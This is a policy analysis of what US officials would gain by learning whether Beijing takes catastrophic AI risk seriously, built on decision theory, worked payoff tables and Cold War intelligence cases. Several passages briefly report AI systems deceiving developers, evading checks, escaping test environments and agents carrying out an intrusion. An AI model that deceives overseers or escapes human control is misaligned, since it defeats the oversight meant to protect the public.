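# The value of information about Chinese frontier AI practices for US strategy

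## What the United States does not know about Chinese AI, and why it matters

The value of information about Chinese frontier AI is how much the US government could expect its own AI policy to improve if it learned more about China's AI before choosing that policy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. American and Chinese companies dominate that work, and the Chinese models trail the American ones by months. US officials can easily learn some of what they want to know by downloading and testing many of the leading Chinese models. But the best US policy also depends on how much China's leaders would give up to prevent an AI catastrophe, which officials must largely infer because Politburo deliberations are secret.

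Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of severe harm to a whole society, or to many countries at once. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists as examples the development of dangerous pathogens with a model's help, AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, and systems that escape human control. The paper describes the evidence for these risks as inconclusive but growing, and cites developers' own reports of models that behave deceptively or get around the checks on them. Pathogens can cross borders, so Americans have a stake in how carefully Chinese companies test their models.

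Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes government support as a substantial reason for this, though that support is not guaranteed to last. Open weights can help defenders. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to analyze a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse or block harmful requests.

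### The Chinese actors

Four companies come up repeatedly in this report. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model, released in January 2025, caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any US company had before. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which developers use around the world. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, one of which bypassed the confines of a British government test environment in August 2026. Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, makes the GLM models, including the one Hugging Face used.

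On the government side, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues many of the country's AI rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research academy that also evaluates models. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes.

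### Race, restrain or hedge

Reduced to essentials, the United States has three options.

The United States can race, widening its lead as fast as it can and refusing to slow down for any Chinese offer. Chris McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that closing the loopholes in controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools would increase the lead from months to years. Jessica Brandt, in the same collection, would consider sanctions on Chinese firms that extract capabilities from American models by training on their outputs. The United States could still test American models at home while racing, but it could not wait for anyone.

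The United States can propose mutual restraint, with limits that bind both countries and some way for each to check on the other. The limits might be a ceiling on certain kinds of training, or tests that a model must pass before release. So far the two governments have mostly agreed to talk. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue in May 2026, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they agreed to a safety channel in September. After they met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these announcements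 set a limit on how capable a model either country may build. Trump had rejected global AI regulation that same week in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The United States can instead hedge, choosing a policy that works tolerably well whatever Beijing turns out to want. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a policy of this kind called "AI safety in parallel." Each country keeps building AI and reduces risk for its own reasons, whatever the other does, while the two share model-testing methods and warnings about emerging threats. Binding agreements would be a bonus. As a rule of thumb for what to share, Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Chan (2026),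 in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee, likewise would keep export controls while developing common safety protocols. One of Chan's reasons is that an attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees all of it.

The ranking of these options changes with the kind of government on the other side.

| US choice | If Beijing would accept costs too | If it would not |
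|---|---|---|
| Race | Forgoes a deal that could have lowered the risk to both countries | Keeps the largest lead and forgoes nothing, since no deal was on offer |
| Propose mutual restraint | Does best: both countries slow down or add safeguards | Risks slowing American developers while Chinese ones catch up |
| Hedge | Lowers the risk somewhat, by less than a deal would | Gives up some of the lead, keeps some protection |

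Not everyone will accept the table. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from American companies moving too fast would slow them down in either column, and someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched would race in either. Information about Beijing is worth almost nothing to these two people, because no discovery would change what they do. The information is useful to people in between, who take the danger seriously but also worry about being the only ones to act on it.

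### What "serious" and "indifferent" mean

Here, "Beijing" means the top leaders of the Communist Party and the state, who can bind everyone else in China. Beijing is "serious" about catastrophic AI risk if it would give up something it otherwise wants in order to limit that risk, provided the United States did the same, and "indifferent" if it would not. Giving something up could mean delaying the release of a strong model, delaying a military project, or letting foreign inspectors into data centers.

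The proviso about the United States matters because a government that refuses to slow down alone has not shown indifference, since many American officials would refuse too. Seriousness is also different from safety posture, which is what a government or developer does about severe risks through testing, safeguards, release decisions, rules and enforcement. Outsiders can see part of that posture, but they have to infer seriousness, because it is about what leaders would do if they received an offer that perhaps nobody has made yet.

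Some observations would be fairly direct evidence of whether Beijing is serious about AI safety or indifferent to it. Regulators would show seriousness if they held back a leading Chinese model for months because it gave too much help with pathogens, and its developer lost customers to a rival. Consent to outside inspection on equal terms would also count as seriousness. It would suggest indifference if officials saw the same test result and approved the model anyway, or if Beijing rejected a reciprocal, verifiable limit that burdened both sides about equally. Sheehan adds that Chinese officials might treat safety as a concession to trade for looser chip controls, and thinks the Americans should walk away if they do. By the definition used here, demanding more than equal restraint in return is evidence of indifference, but weak evidence, because serious governments also bargain.

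Much of the news about Chinese AI policy reveals little about whether Beijing would agree to a joint slowdown. In September 2026, Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Ten days earlier, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) had described China's leadership taking nearly the opposite position. Both episodes are consistent with a government that would accept a joint slowdown and with one that would not. Urging safeguards on a president who is going to decline them commits Beijing to nothing, and a government that rejects a call to slow down might still accept an offer to slow down together.

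Even a real sacrifice can mislead observers if the leadership made it for some other reason. Baidu, the search company, had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the CAC to finish its rules and grant a license before opening it to the public. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a skeptic on whether China is racing, uses the delay to show a willingness to slow deployment for control and social stability. The delay does show that, but it doesn't show whether the same officials would hold up a product over a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The state security minister's essay of September 2026 makes this harder to judge because one of the six AI risks it listed, in Rao's account, was a threat to the security of the political regime.

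### Four layers inside "China"

"China" can refer to at least four groups: top leaders, regulators, companies and researchers. They want different things, and evidence about one group is often poor evidence about another. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi and that party officials do not fully control the companies.

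Chinese researchers' views are the easiest to learn. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first on superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, in an interview published by state media, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Singer and colleagues believe the experts around CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but they are much less sure about China's leaders. They think the leaders support the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that the leaders' immediate priority is growth.

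The regulators and state institutes have mixed duties. CAICT, for example, belongs to the safety association and tests models. Its president also used an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), to relay Xi's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for the country. Companies may not know what the state intends for them. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, lab leaders said the government had not pressured them to stop releasing weights, while the press was reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes this mismatch.

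Neither a developer's thin safeguards nor a Beijing professor's worry establishes how seriously China's leadership takes AI risk. Thin safeguards still matter, because a model's danger does not depend on what Xi thinks of it.

### What China is after

Analysts' oldest disagreement about China's aims is over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at essentially all cognitive work. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, traces the goal from a 2017 national plan that called for research on general AI models, through a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing in 2020, to the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. On this reading, frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy are parts of one project. DeepSeek's founder, Liang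 Wenfeng, has also said that AGI is the destination, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

Much of the official evidence rests on the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI." After the Politburo first used the term in 2023, an article in *People's Daily* explained it in roughly that more modest sense. ChinaTalk's skeptic adds that when the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it wanted data centers with 1,024 processors, tiny by American standards, and listed them beside the metaverse. ChinaTalk found the skeptic more persuasive, but said it would reverse that verdict if the government or big investors pooled resources on a radical scale while changing their public tone.

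The main alternative view comes from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, and from Chan's testimony the following month. Chan holds that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, even if DeepSeek and Alibaba speak of it. They want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals and government offices. On this view, there are several contests: making models cheaper to run, getting people at home and abroad to adopt them, building AI into robots and vehicles, and making chips without foreign suppliers. Spending fits this view, since Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. The Chinese firm Unitree alone made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

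But spending patterns do not show whether China runs these races by choice. Chan himself attributes them to both Beijing's priorities and a shortage of chips and capital. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese firms would build giant clusters if they had more chips. The skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, underused sites. If the believer is right, China's apparent lack of interest in AGI could disappear once it has more chips.

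Other analysts see growing worry about catastrophe. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still bound up with geopolitical competition. A month later, the CAC issued a framework that raised the possibility that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must "always remain under human control." In November, *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

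Many people in China are also sceptical of Western warnings about AI. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that to many of them catastrophe feels remote, and that they would expect the state to deal with a rogue system by shutting it down and detaining those responsible. Official attitudes also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth, depending on how strong China thinks its technology and economy are. An accurate finding about Beijing's views could therefore be out of date a year later.

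None of these readings settles whether Beijing is serious. Leaders racing to build AGI might still sign a mutual limit because they fear losing the race or winning it with a system they could not control. Leaders who care mainly about factories and robots might ignore catastrophic risk because they do not believe in the technology that would cause it. They might also readily accept limits, since they would be promising not to train models they never planned to train. That promise would not make them serious in the sense used here, though the United States might still welcome it.

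## How the value of information is calculated

The US government could use analysts, spies, model tests or direct talks to find out whether Beijing is serious, all of which cost money and take time. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to estimate what such an effort is worth before its findings are known. Its basic rule is that information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice.

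Two works from the 1960s turned this idea into a practical method. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reissue of their 1961 book, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to deciding how much sample data is worth collecting. In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that would go to the lowest bidder. He calculated the most the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid by subtracting the profit it could expect without that information from the profit it could expect if it learned the rival bid first.

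### The formulas

Call the possible actions *a* and the possible states of the world *s*. P(s) is the probability of a state, and U(a,s) is the payoff, a number for how good the result is when someone takes action *a* in state *s*. A decision-maker who learns nothing more should take the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability:

$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

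Now suppose an infallible informant will reveal the true state before the choice. The decision-maker can then pick the best action for that state. Nobody knows yet which state the informant will name, so the calculation averages over all of them. Subtracting V₀ gives the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a U(a,s) - V_0$$

Real evidence is fallible. Call it a signal, *x*, which makes some states more probable and others less. The decision-maker sees the signal, revises the probabilities, and takes the best action given the revised ones. The expected value of imperfect information is:

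$$\text{EVII} = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,U(a,s) - V_0$$

Here P(s|x) is the probability of the state once the signal is known. Bayes' rule supplies it from the probability of seeing that signal in each state:

$$P(s\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(x)}$$

*Value of Information*, a lecture by Gross for engineering students, applies these formulas to an investor choosing between stocks and a savings account. A high-risk stock has the best average return, 580. A clairvoyant who always knew whether the market would rise, stay flat or fall would increase that to 1,000, so the clairvoyant's information is worth 420. An economist with a good but imperfect record would increase it to 822, so the economist's information is worth 242. When either of them predicts a rise, the investor buys the stock she would have bought anyway. All the value comes from the other predictions, which lead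 her to choose the savings account instead.

No signal can be worth more than perfect information, and free information never makes the expected result worse. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published proof of the second claim to Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give the intuition. Someone who learns first can pick the best option for each possible finding, and the average of those best results is at least as high as the best average result available to someone who chooses first. The net value of information is its value minus the cost of getting it.

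### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance that Beijing is serious is 0.4, and each outcome for the United States has a score from 0 to 100.

| US choice | Beijing serious (0.4) | Beijing indifferent (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 60 | 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 |
| Restraint | 100 | 0 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 |
| Hedge | 70 | 50 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 |

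Hedging wins with 58, although it is the best choice in neither column.

If *p* is the chance that Beijing is serious, racing is worth 60 − 20*p*, restraint 100*p*, and hedging 50 + 20*p*. Racing and hedging are equal when 60 − 20*p* = 50 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Hedging and restraint are equal when 50 + 20*p* = 100*p*, which gives *p* = 0.625. So the United States should race below 0.25, propose restraint above 0.625, and hedge in between. Even evidence that moves *p* from 0.4 to 0.55 would not change the decision, because hedging is the best option at both values.

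With perfect information, the United States would propose restraint if Beijing were serious and race if it were indifferent. The expected value is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. Subtracting the 58 from hedging leaves 18, the most that any information about Beijing's seriousness could be worth in this example.

Unlike the infallible informant, a team of analysts might give the correct verdict, "serious" or "indifferent," only 80 percent of the time, whichever is true. The team will answer "serious" if Beijing is serious and they are right (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), or if Beijing is indifferent and they are wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so the chance of that verdict is 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Beijing is serious after a "serious" verdict is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. After an "indifferent" verdict, it is 0.08 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.14. The same steps work for a team that is right 60 percent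 of the time.

| Team and verdict | Chance of verdict | Revised chance Beijing is serious | Race | Restraint | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent, "serious" | 0.44 | 0.727 | 45.5 | **72.7** | 64.5 |
| 80 percent, "indifferent" | 0.56 | 0.143 | **57.1** | 14.3 | 52.9 |
| 60 percent, "serious" | 0.48 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 50.0 | **60.0** |
| 60 percent, "indifferent" | 0.52 | 0.308 | 53.8 | 30.8 | **56.2** |

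Either verdict from the better team would move the probability across a threshold. The United States would propose restraint after one and race after the other, for an expected payoff of 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 57.1 = 64. The team's work is therefore worth 6 points, a third of the value of perfect information. The weaker team is right more often than not, but its verdicts would move the probability to 0.5 or 0.31, and hedging is still best at both. The expected payoff stays at 58, so the weaker team's work is worth nothing.

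The 6 points are an average, and the better team's report could still leave the United States worse off. Pettigrew points out that true evidence can still lead someone to a worse choice. There is a 12 percent chance that the team wrongly reports "serious", in which case the United States gets 0 points from restraint instead of 50 from hedging. There is an 8 percent chance of the opposite mistake, which loses 30 points. On average, these errors lose 8.4 points and correct verdicts gain 14.4, for a net gain of 6.

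With these payoffs, a team has no value unless it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Just above two-thirds, an "indifferent" verdict becomes convincing enough to justify racing, and above about 71 percent, a "serious" verdict also justifies restraint. A team that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 12 points, twice as much as one that is right 80 percent of the time. Several cheap, weak efforts might therefore achieve less than one good one, unless someone can combine their results into a judgment accurate enough to cross a threshold.

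### When people dispute the numbers

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the chance that Beijing is serious, and that experts would give very different estimates. The CIA faced this problem in August 1969, when some intelligence officers feared that the Soviet Union was about to attack China's young nuclear program. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts, each from a different office, estimated the probability of an attack within the next month at 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85.

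If six advisers disagreed this much about Beijing and AI, then by the thresholds above two would race, one would be torn between racing and hedging, two would hedge, and one would propose restraint. But they would be closer on whether to investigate, and might agree to pay for the same research. Perfect information would be worth between 9 and 18 points to each of them, and the 80 percent team would be worth something to all six, though less than 1 point to the adviser at 0.85.

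The CIA experiment also tried a remedy. Each week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them and estimated how probable each would have been if an attack was coming and if it was not. Bayes' rule was then used to calculate the probability of an attack from these estimates. No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the calculated probability had always stayed below the one they gave by intuition. That is weak support for the method, since any procedure that lowered the probabilities would have looked good that month. Fisk was more impressed that the method recorded how each analyst interpreted the evidence. The records showed everyone that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign that war would not happen. Zlotnick, who had worked on similar research as a CIA analyst, makes a related argument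 in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly.

The payoffs in the table are harder to defend than the probabilities, because they depend on values as well as facts. They include scores for restraint if Beijing cheats, which some people think would be ruinous, and for racing past a willing partner, which others think would be. Analysts usually respond with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the doubtful numbers and seeing whether the answer changes. Hedging beats racing by only 6 points in the example, so an adviser who scored hedging 10 points lower in both columns would recommend racing instead. The value of a signal can be just as sensitive to such changes.

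| Payoffs | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80 percent team |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 6 |
| Restraint with an indifferent Beijing is worth −100, not 0 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Racing against a serious Beijing is worth 0, not 40 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Both changes | 18 | 0 |

Perfect information keeps its value throughout, because a decision-maker who knows the truth never makes either mistake. The fallible team loses value because its verdicts might lead to one. An official who fears both mistakes would keep hedging whatever the team concluded, and would pay only for a team that was right more than about 82 percent of the time. This effect can be stronger when the stakes are higher, so catastrophic risk does not automatically make more intelligence worth buying.

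Oldham's *A Value for Information*, a Cold War paper that the CIA later released, uses simulated nuclear wars to study how precisely the United States needed to know the location of Soviet missile sites. Under the forces expected for 1970, reducing the average error below about 1,500 feet gained nothing. As a sensitivity analysis, Oldham then pushed the assumptions as far as seemed reasonable, making American weapons much less powerful but more accurate and the Soviet sites much harder to destroy. The threshold fell to about 300 feet. More accurate maps than that would have wasted money under either set of assumptions.

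Oldham also proposed a way to put a dollar value on a "point". If better information reduces the damage from a war by some amount, the information is worth what it would cost to get the same reduction by buying more weapons. An official weighing the 80 percent team could ask what it would cost to gain 6 points some other way, perhaps through stronger defenses against engineered pathogens. But Oldham was valuing information about the locations and numbers of weapons, which are much easier to simulate than a leader's willingness to accept limits on AI. Oldham left open whether the technique would work outside military matters.

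Another reply is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If an official puts the chance that Beijing is serious between 0.3 and 0.6, hedging is best throughout that range, so the official doesn't need a more exact number. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, each option is best in part of it, and the official needs a further rule. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Hedging never falls below 54 in that range, while racing can fall to 46 and restraint to 20, so the official would hedge under this rule.

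When probabilities are given as ranges, a cautious person may pay to avoid free information. Bradley and Steele describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss will pick an urn, and someone offers a bet that pays 3 if the marble drawn from it is black and costs 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Once the bettor learns which urn the coin has picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and a bettor who looks only at the worst case will refuse the bet. Foreseeing this, such a bettor would pay almost 1 to avoid hearing the result of the toss.

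Something similar could happen if Americans learned which Chinese ministry would handle AI negotiations but knew nothing about its position. Bradley and Steele's preferred rule permits any option unless another option beats it at every probability in the range. The rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid information, but it sometimes permits them to. This is a weaker guarantee than single probabilities give, and officials who use ranges should expect some findings to leave them less sure what to do.

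### More than two kinds of Beijing

The formulas work with any number of states. Choosing the right states is harder, since "serious" and "indifferent" each cover several quite different governments. Zlotnick gives the example of a big power massing troops on a small neighbor's border. In hindsight, the troops look like strong evidence of an invasion. But at the time, an analyst may already have concluded that the alternative to invasion is a campaign of threats. Massed troops are almost as likely in that case, so they barely change the odds. Chinese agreement to AI talks could be ambiguous in the same way, because it fits both a serious government and an indifferent one that hopes to get looser chip controls in return.

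Dividing the states more finely can also reduce the value of information. Beijing might sincerely want limits but be unable to make Chinese companies obey them. Suppose the 0.4 chance that Beijing is serious consists of a 0.25 chance that it could also enforce a deal and a 0.15 chance that it could not, and that the payoffs in the second case are 50 for racing, 30 for restraint and 60 for hedging. Hedging is still the best choice, with an expected payoff of 56.5. But an infallible informant who could report only whether Beijing was serious would now be worth 9 points, half as much as before, because some of the deals the United States then proposed would fail. An informant who could also report whether Beijing could enforce a deal would be worth 13.5. An analyst who leaves out enforcement will therefore overestimate the value of learning what Chinese leaders want.

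Analysts have no complete list of states to consult, and each state they add needs its own probability and payoffs. It makes sense to add only those that would change the best action, as enforcement does here.

### When Beijing reacts to American policy

American choices may change Beijing's attitude, which the calculation so far has treated as fixed. Pettigrew notes that the standard theory assumes that the choice doesn't affect the state of the world, and that assumption is doubtful here. An American race might convince Chinese leaders that restraint is a trick, and a credible American offer might strengthen officials in Beijing who want limits.

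Zlotnick uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, hoping to keep them out. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might overlook that purpose and raise the odds that missiles were coming, because such warnings are more common when missiles are on their way. Zlotnick advises estimating the warning's effect directly, by asking what the odds would be after it if they had been even before it.

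For AI policy, this means giving each American option its own probability that Beijing is serious. Suppose that a serious offer of mutual restraint would raise that probability from 0.4 to 0.6, while hedging would leave it at 0.4. Restraint is then worth 60 and hedging 58, so restraint becomes the best choice before anyone has collected any intelligence. Learning how Beijing would respond to an offer may be more valuable than learning its present attitude, which only partly predicts that response.

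As long as American policy can't change Beijing's attitude, only the payoff differences within a column matter. Adding 30 points to every payoff in the "serious" column wouldn't change any choice or any value of information. Once policy can move Beijing from one column to the other, payoffs also have to be comparable across columns. In the original table they aren't, because racing scores 60 against an indifferent Beijing and 40 against a serious one, and the lower score includes regret over a missed deal. Taken literally, these scores imply that the United States would gain by racing in a way that made Beijing indifferent, which is absurd.

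Attitudes also change without American pressure. Zlotnick observes that a Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive was, at best, evidence about Soviet policy at that time, and that such evidence loses value as governments reconsider. Given the past swings in Chinese AI policy, a team that is right 80 percent of the time about Beijing's current attitudes may be much less accurate about its attitudes in two years, when it would have to keep an agreement. Accuracy would fall further if Chinese officials knew what evidence the team was watching and staged it. The calculation should therefore use the accuracy the team's judgment will have when the United States acts on it.

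## Capabilities and intentions as targets of intelligence

Intelligence agencies study a rival's capabilities (what it can do) and its intentions (what it plans to do). China's capabilities include its stock of AI chips and the skill of its models, while its intentions include whether Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk. In the worked example, the better team of analysts correctly judged whether Beijing was serious 80 percent of the time. Whether a real team could do as well depends on how much outsiders can learn about intentions.

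Capabilities are usually easier to establish than intentions because they take up space and leave traces. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who points out that armed forces sit in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are too numerous to hide. An agency can count them every year and see the trend. An intention may exist only in a few people's heads and can change without any physical sign.

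AI fits this pattern only partly. Data centers are large and draw a lot of power, and anyone can test an open-weight model. But smugglers can carry chips across a border, and satellites can't photograph the files that make up a trained model or a better training method, which may amount to a few lines of code and the know-how of the people who wrote them. American analysts can therefore expect to be surer of how much computing power China has than of what Chinese engineers are doing with it.

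### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts also distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is an existing fact that someone could find out. A mystery is a matter that nobody has settled yet, so even full access to Beijing's files wouldn't reveal the answer. The intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton, in a passage that *Review of Sensemaking* (2022) reproduces, calls secrets "puzzles." His examples are how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had and whether al-Qaeda has fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. Mysteries, he writes, lie in the future and depend on events that haven't happened yet.

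Intentions can be knowable or mysteries. Lord Butler, who led Britain's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, classed an enemy's intentions as knowable, like the makeup of its army, but gave what a leader truly believes as an example of a mystery (quoted in geopolitic.ro, 2024). That seems too strict by Treverton's test, since a belief exists now even if no document records it, and a confidant might report it. But the leader may have misled the confidant, or may not have thought the matter through.

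The main questions about Chinese AI run from plain secrets to plain mysteries.

| Question about China | Secret or mystery | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced AI chips does it hold? | Secret | Some chips arrive by smuggling, and many sit in small, scattered sites |
| How capable are its models? | Secret, if the developer has not released the model | Outsiders can test only what they can get hold of |
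| How far have its companies automated AI research? | Secret | The evidence is inside the companies, which may not know how much time AI saves them |
| What did developers' own safety tests find? | Secret | The results are in private files and in employees' memories |
| What do its leaders believe about catastrophic risk? | Partly each | The beliefs may be private, vague or unformed |
| What would Beijing do in an AI crisis? | Mystery | The answer depends on the crisis and on what Washington does |

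China's seriousness about mutual restraint belongs near the bottom of the table, because its leaders may never have discussed an American offer of equal restraint. Spying could uncover their negotiating position if they have agreed on one. If they haven't, more spying won't help, but a real American offer might, because they would then have to decide.

Officials tend to ask about mysteries. According to the CIA's *Limits of Prediction*, many of policymakers' requests to analysts amount to asking what will happen, which people are bad at foreseeing. An analyst can at best give probabilities for a mystery and name the events that would change them.

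Safety practice has features of both capability and intention. Outsiders could in principle discover whether a developer tests its models for the ability to help people make pathogens, and whether it withholds a model that fails. These choices also take time and money, so they hint at what the people who made them care about, though a company's caution is weak evidence of the Politburo's intentions.

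A government can also choose to accept losses in order to be believed. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recommends this for AI and suggests that policymakers make promises they could not break without political, reputational or financial loss.

### The dispute over knowing intentions

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether one great power can learn another's intentions. John Mearsheimer thinks governments should not count on it. In his theory, offensive realism, no authority stands above states to protect them, so leaders must assume the worst about their rivals and track their rivals' power. An American official who accepted this would collect intelligence on Chinese chips and models and spend little on learning the Politburo's views, since no finding about those views could safely change US strategy.

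Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame supplied much of the supporting argument, which he summarized in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, published by the Belfer Center in 2015. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie. Knowing a state's goals wouldn't reveal its plans, because a government that wants only security might seek it by destroying its rivals. Even with access to the archives, scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination.

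Rosato also doubts that a state's conduct reveals its intentions. He argues that great powers seldom disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, and that they can break the rules of the institutions they join. Conduct can mislead too, because aggressive states have reason to look peaceful and peaceful states have reason to look tough. His most important objection is that even a correct assessment of intentions can become outdated when new leaders take over or current ones change their minds.

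Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are more optimistic. They share the idea of the costly signal, an action that a state with good intentions would be much more willing to take than a state with bad ones. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarize the claim, a benign state should be able to find a gesture costly enough to be believable but not so costly that making it is too dangerous. Costly actions can also signal bad intentions. Glaser argues that an arms buildup can convince a rival that the state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, he argues that a state's strategy should depend partly on what it knows about its rival's motives.

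An action is stronger evidence that Beijing is serious if it requires a sacrifice that an indifferent government would be unlikely to make. In the worked example, the chance that Beijing is serious starts at 0.4. If Chinese leaders give a speech about AI safety, which a serious government would do with probability 0.9 and an indifferent one with probability 0.8, Bayes' rule raises that chance only to 0.43. If they instead make a large sacrifice, with probability 0.6 if serious and 0.1 if indifferent, the chance rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.8, well above the 0.625 at which the United States should propose restraint. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.1 for the speech and 6 for the sacrifice.

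The same calculation can include Rosato's point about change. If one in four serious governments would turn indifferent before a deal took effect, and no indifferent government would turn serious, the probability that the government is serious would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and hedging would again be the best choice.

The two camps also disagree about whether a state's weapons can reveal its intentions. Jervis argued in 1978 that where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can show peaceful intentions by buying the defensive kind. Rosato answers that governments tried to tell them apart at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 and failed. The same problem is serious for AI, since one model can help a hospital find flaws in its software and help an attacker exploit them. China could hardly show good intentions by building only "defensive" models, so it would have to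 use some other signal, such as accepting a delay or an inspection.

Rosato, however, asks whether a great power can be confident that a rival will stay peaceful over the medium to long term. A deal on AI training requires much less confidence, especially if inspectors could spot a breach early enough for Washington to respond.

Not knowing Beijing's intentions also does not mean that the United States should race. In the worked example, an official who assumes that Beijing is indifferent would race, but a cautious official who has no idea what Beijing intends would hedge. Mearsheimer's advice therefore depends on both Rosato's skepticism and a judgment that trusting a hostile Beijing would be much worse than rebuffing one willing to cooperate.

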